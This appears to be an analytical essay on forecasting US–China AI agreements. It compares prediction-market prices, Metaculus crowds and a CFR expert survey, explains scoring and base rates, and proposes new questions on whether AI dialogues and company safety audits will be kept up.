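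Respondents were told to suppose that a binding framework would emerge, and the largest group thought a US–China agreement was the most probable driver. Brandt and Segal call such an agreement "a dim prospect" in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, and write that over 70% of respondents see a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. But respondents were asked only how much an accident within three years would shift their estimates. A forecaster could use the answers to update after an accident, but not to estimate the chance of one.

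### Markets and commentary around the 2026 summits

On Polymarket, people bet on events by trading contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so a contract's price is a rough probability. Polymarket's *Trump-Xi Summit* included a contract on whether the Trump administration would announce a US–China AI safety channel by 22 May 2026. Before the leaders met in Beijing, its price implied a 47% chance, but people had traded only $151. Struct's record of early trades, *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel*, shows the price of a "yes" falling from 65 cents to 38 in about three hours, with no trade above $13.

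After the summit, the price on Polymarket was 8%. Semafor reported that Scott Bessent had said the two countries would discuss best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. Under the contract's rules, a dialogue counted as a channel, but only if it was definitively announced. Traders probably thought a plan to talk did not qualify. Orrery's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a page that tracks these markets, later showed the contract at 100 cents, up about 94 in a day, while one dispute was pending among the seven related contracts. If the contract did pay out, the traders were badly wrong even after the summit had ended, and they would have misjudged how the rules applied to what the diplomats had already done.

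People on Manifold mostly trade with play money. Its market *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* showed a 25% chance by the end of 2027, but nobody had traded, so this was only the starting probability. The automated system that wrote the question in April 2026 put the chance at 7%. Another market, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, had nine traders and showed a 23% chance by the end of 2033. A moratorium by an American-led coalition could count even if China refused to join, as long as the coalition committed to enforcing it against outsiders. A third Manifold question defined an AI treaty as a binding one with at least three signatories, which would exclude a treaty between the United States and China alone.

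Most commentators gave no numerical forecasts before the September summit. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds "Don't count them out either" in its title, so almost no result could have proved it wrong. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considered a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation, which is roughly what happened. In *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*, Goddard (2026) quoted a former Trump official who told Politico that "there isn't a deal to be had on AI". Three days later, both governments had announced a dialogue and an incident channel. The official may have meant a grand bargain, in which case the remark still stands. A probability for a clearly defined event would have avoided this ambiguity.

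### Forecasters seldom count past agreements

The forecasters in the 2022 nuclear project used base rates for conflicts rather than agreements. To estimate the chance that China would use force in contested territory before 2028, they started from its clashes on the Indian border and its other territorial wars, then adjusted for recent events to reach 27%. They debated at length whether to count a 2020 clash in the Galwan Valley, because nobody could establish exactly where it had happened.

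Written reasons for forecasts about AI agreements are much looser. According to the rationale for Manifold's benchmark question, shared technical standards have been "much rarer than generic communiques", but it gives no count of either. On Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, 86 forecasters gave a 35% chance to a new body with at least three G7 members. The main factors listed beside the question were American opposition and the possibility that disasters would force countries to cooperate. Neither was about how often states create such bodies or how long it takes them. Brandt and Segal suggest that some of their respondents had Cold War arms control in mind, but this is a guess, because they did not ask respondents for a reference class. Guest, who averaged five reference classes, is an exception.

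The crowds are a more useful check because they did not start from the same lists of treaties as the forecast. If they had, their agreement with it would add little evidence. But a crowd that follows current politics may never have considered how often agreements go dormant.

### Why a correct 1% proves so little

The first deadline in both Metaculus treaty questions was the start of 2025. Forecasters gave each a 1% chance late in 2024, and no such treaty existed by then. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) shows a baseline score of 98.2 for the crowd. For a yes-or-no question, that score is

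100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability given to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty scores 100, so 98.2 corresponds to about 98.8% on "no". That looks excellent, but the peer score, which compares forecasters with one another, was only 1.0. Nearly everyone had given almost the same answer.

The question opened in March 2024, before the two governments had held their first official talks on AI, so predicting that they would not have a treaty in force within ten months took no special skill. A "no" is also only 1.02 times as likely if the true chance was 1% as if it was 3% (0.99 ÷ 0.97). About 147 such questions in a row would have to resolve as "no" before the evidence favoured 1% over 3% by 20 to 1.

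None of this tests a forecaster's judgement about how long an agreement would last. Two people who both gave 1% to a treaty by 2025 would get identical scores, even if one thought such a treaty would have a 90% chance of lasting five years and the other thought 20%.

Forecasts nearer the middle of the range are more informative when they resolve. In Good Judgment Open's *When will the US and China next sign or announce any agreement* (2025), 25 forecasters predicted when the next deal on tariffs or export controls would come. They gave 51% to the earliest of four periods, and the deal came 12 days after the question opened. Their Brier score, the sum of the squared errors, was 0.38, where lower is better. Giving each period 25% would have scored 0.75, so the crowd showed some skill at timing an announcement, at least in this case.

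### What would settle each question

| Question | Source | Date | Forecasters | Chance | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI treaty before 2030 | Metaculus | 2025 | 26 | 26% | Signature |
| Both party to an AI treaty by 2030 | Metaculus | 2025 | 22 | 16% | Being party |
| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | Metaculus | June 2026 | 144 | 9% | Reaching an agreement |
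| New AI safety organisation before 2029 | Metaculus | Undated | 86 | 35% | Founding |
| Moratorium on frontier AGI by the end of 2033 | Manifold | Undated | 9 | 23% | Adoption |
| Shared US–China benchmark by the end of 2027 | Manifold | April 2026 | 0 | 25% | Joint statement |
| US–China AI safety channel by 22 May 2026 | Polymarket | May 2026 | Unknown | 8% | Announcement |
| Verified treaty in force by 2035 | CFR | Spring 2026 | Up to 362 | No probability | Being in force |

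None of the eight forecasts depends on whether anyone complies. The second and last come closest to requiring that an agreement last, because a treaty that collapsed before the deadline might not count. The Polymarket contract requires this least. Its rules accept an announcement "regardless of whether or when" the announced action takes effect, so it would have paid out in full even if the announced channel had never opened.

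Forecasting questions tend to cover summits and signings rather than compliance, for understandable reasons. People want to bet on a summit while it is in the news, and a question about compliance may take years to resolve. Compliance is also harder to judge than a signature. And until September, the United States and China had few AI commitments to comply with.

Conditional questions only partly solve the last problem. Metaculus asked 11 forecasters for the chance of a US–China AI treaty under two conditions. They gave 1% if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not. The first condition was met, so Metaculus annulled the 5% forecast, which can no longer be checked. A question on whether the training treaty would last five years once signed would also be annulled if the treaty were never signed, and the chance of that is about 86% if the 14% estimate is right.

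### Comparing one's own figure with a crowd's

The 7% for the training treaty and the 9% on Metaculus are forecasts of different events, so their closeness doesn't mean they agree. The 7% covers signature by 2033 and five years of compliance, while the 9% covers reaching an agreement before 2029. Their average, 8%, wouldn't be the probability of either event. A forecaster can make a fairer comparison in four steps.

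1. **Match the stage.** The crowd's 9% should be compared with the 14% chance of signature. The later stages have to come from the historical record.
2. **Match the date.** A 9% chance over two and a half years is about 3.7% a year at a constant rate, which gives 25% by the end of 2033.
3. **Match the wording.** The crowd's "agreement" may include a political declaration, whereas the training treaty is binding. If half of such agreements were binding treaties, the 25% would become about 12%.
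4. **Look for the reason for any gap that remains.** It may be in the forecasters' comments, in news since they last updated, or in a case that one side forgot to count.

After these steps, the crowd's forecast is 12%, close to the signature estimate of 14%. The fraction of one half is a guess, though, and using a third to two-thirds instead would give 8% to 16%. The two figures are close enough to keep the signature estimate as it is, but the comparison is too uncertain to narrow its range of 5% to 30%.

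The forecasts still differ on speed. Under Guest's distribution of negotiating times, the chance of a signed treaty by the end of 2028 would be only about 2%, even if leaders were already alarmed. Half of the crowd's 9% is more than twice that. The tariff deal of June 2025 and the incident channel of September 2026 show how fast the two governments can announce something, but neither limited what they could train. News that officials had begun drafting such a limit would be a good reason to move towards the crowd's forecast. Without such news, it is better to keep the lower figure and note the disagreement.

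If the result differs greatly from a published forecast and no reason turns up, it is sensible to move the result some way towards that forecast, and further if the forecast comes from 144 forecasters than if it comes from nine traders. A market price that nobody has traded on deserves no weight. None of these markets or surveys offers a comparison for the 38% forecast that the incident channel will be in visible use at the end of 2028.

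### Two questions about keeping an accord

The following questions concern accords that already exist, so neither needs a condition, and both could open in December 2026.

*Will the United States and China hold at least one session of their AI dialogue in 2027 and at least one in 2028?* The answer is yes only if both governments have publicly confirmed, by 31 January 2029, a session held in each year. Sessions by video count, as do sessions held alongside trade talks if both governments say officials discussed AI as part of the dialogue. A conversation between the two presidents does not count.

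About half of earlier US–China talks were still going after 21 months, and a dialogue that survives could still skip a year, so 45% seems a fair starting estimate. If no session takes place in 2027, forecasters will know the outcome a year early.

*Will at least five of the six companies in the White House accord of September 2026 have an external audit of their models' safety in 2028?* A company counts if it or its auditor publicly confirms by 31 March 2029 that the auditor examined at least one of the company's models, or its safety controls, during 2028. A contract alone does not count. If two of the companies merge, the merged company counts as both.

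If each company has an 80% chance of complying and they act independently, the chance that at least five comply is 66%. At 70% each, it falls to 42%. The 80% comes from promises that were at most 18 months old, and companies can later lose interest or rewrite a policy. An estimate of 55% for at least five complying therefore seems reasonable.

People could disagree about what counts as an examination in the audit question. *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council" for such cases, a group that makes a subjective judgement when public facts don't settle the answer. The council's members should be named before the question opens, and none should work for the companies or their auditors. It would also help to ask forecasters on both questions which past agreements they counted, since a crowd's probability is much easier to check when its reference class is listed with it.
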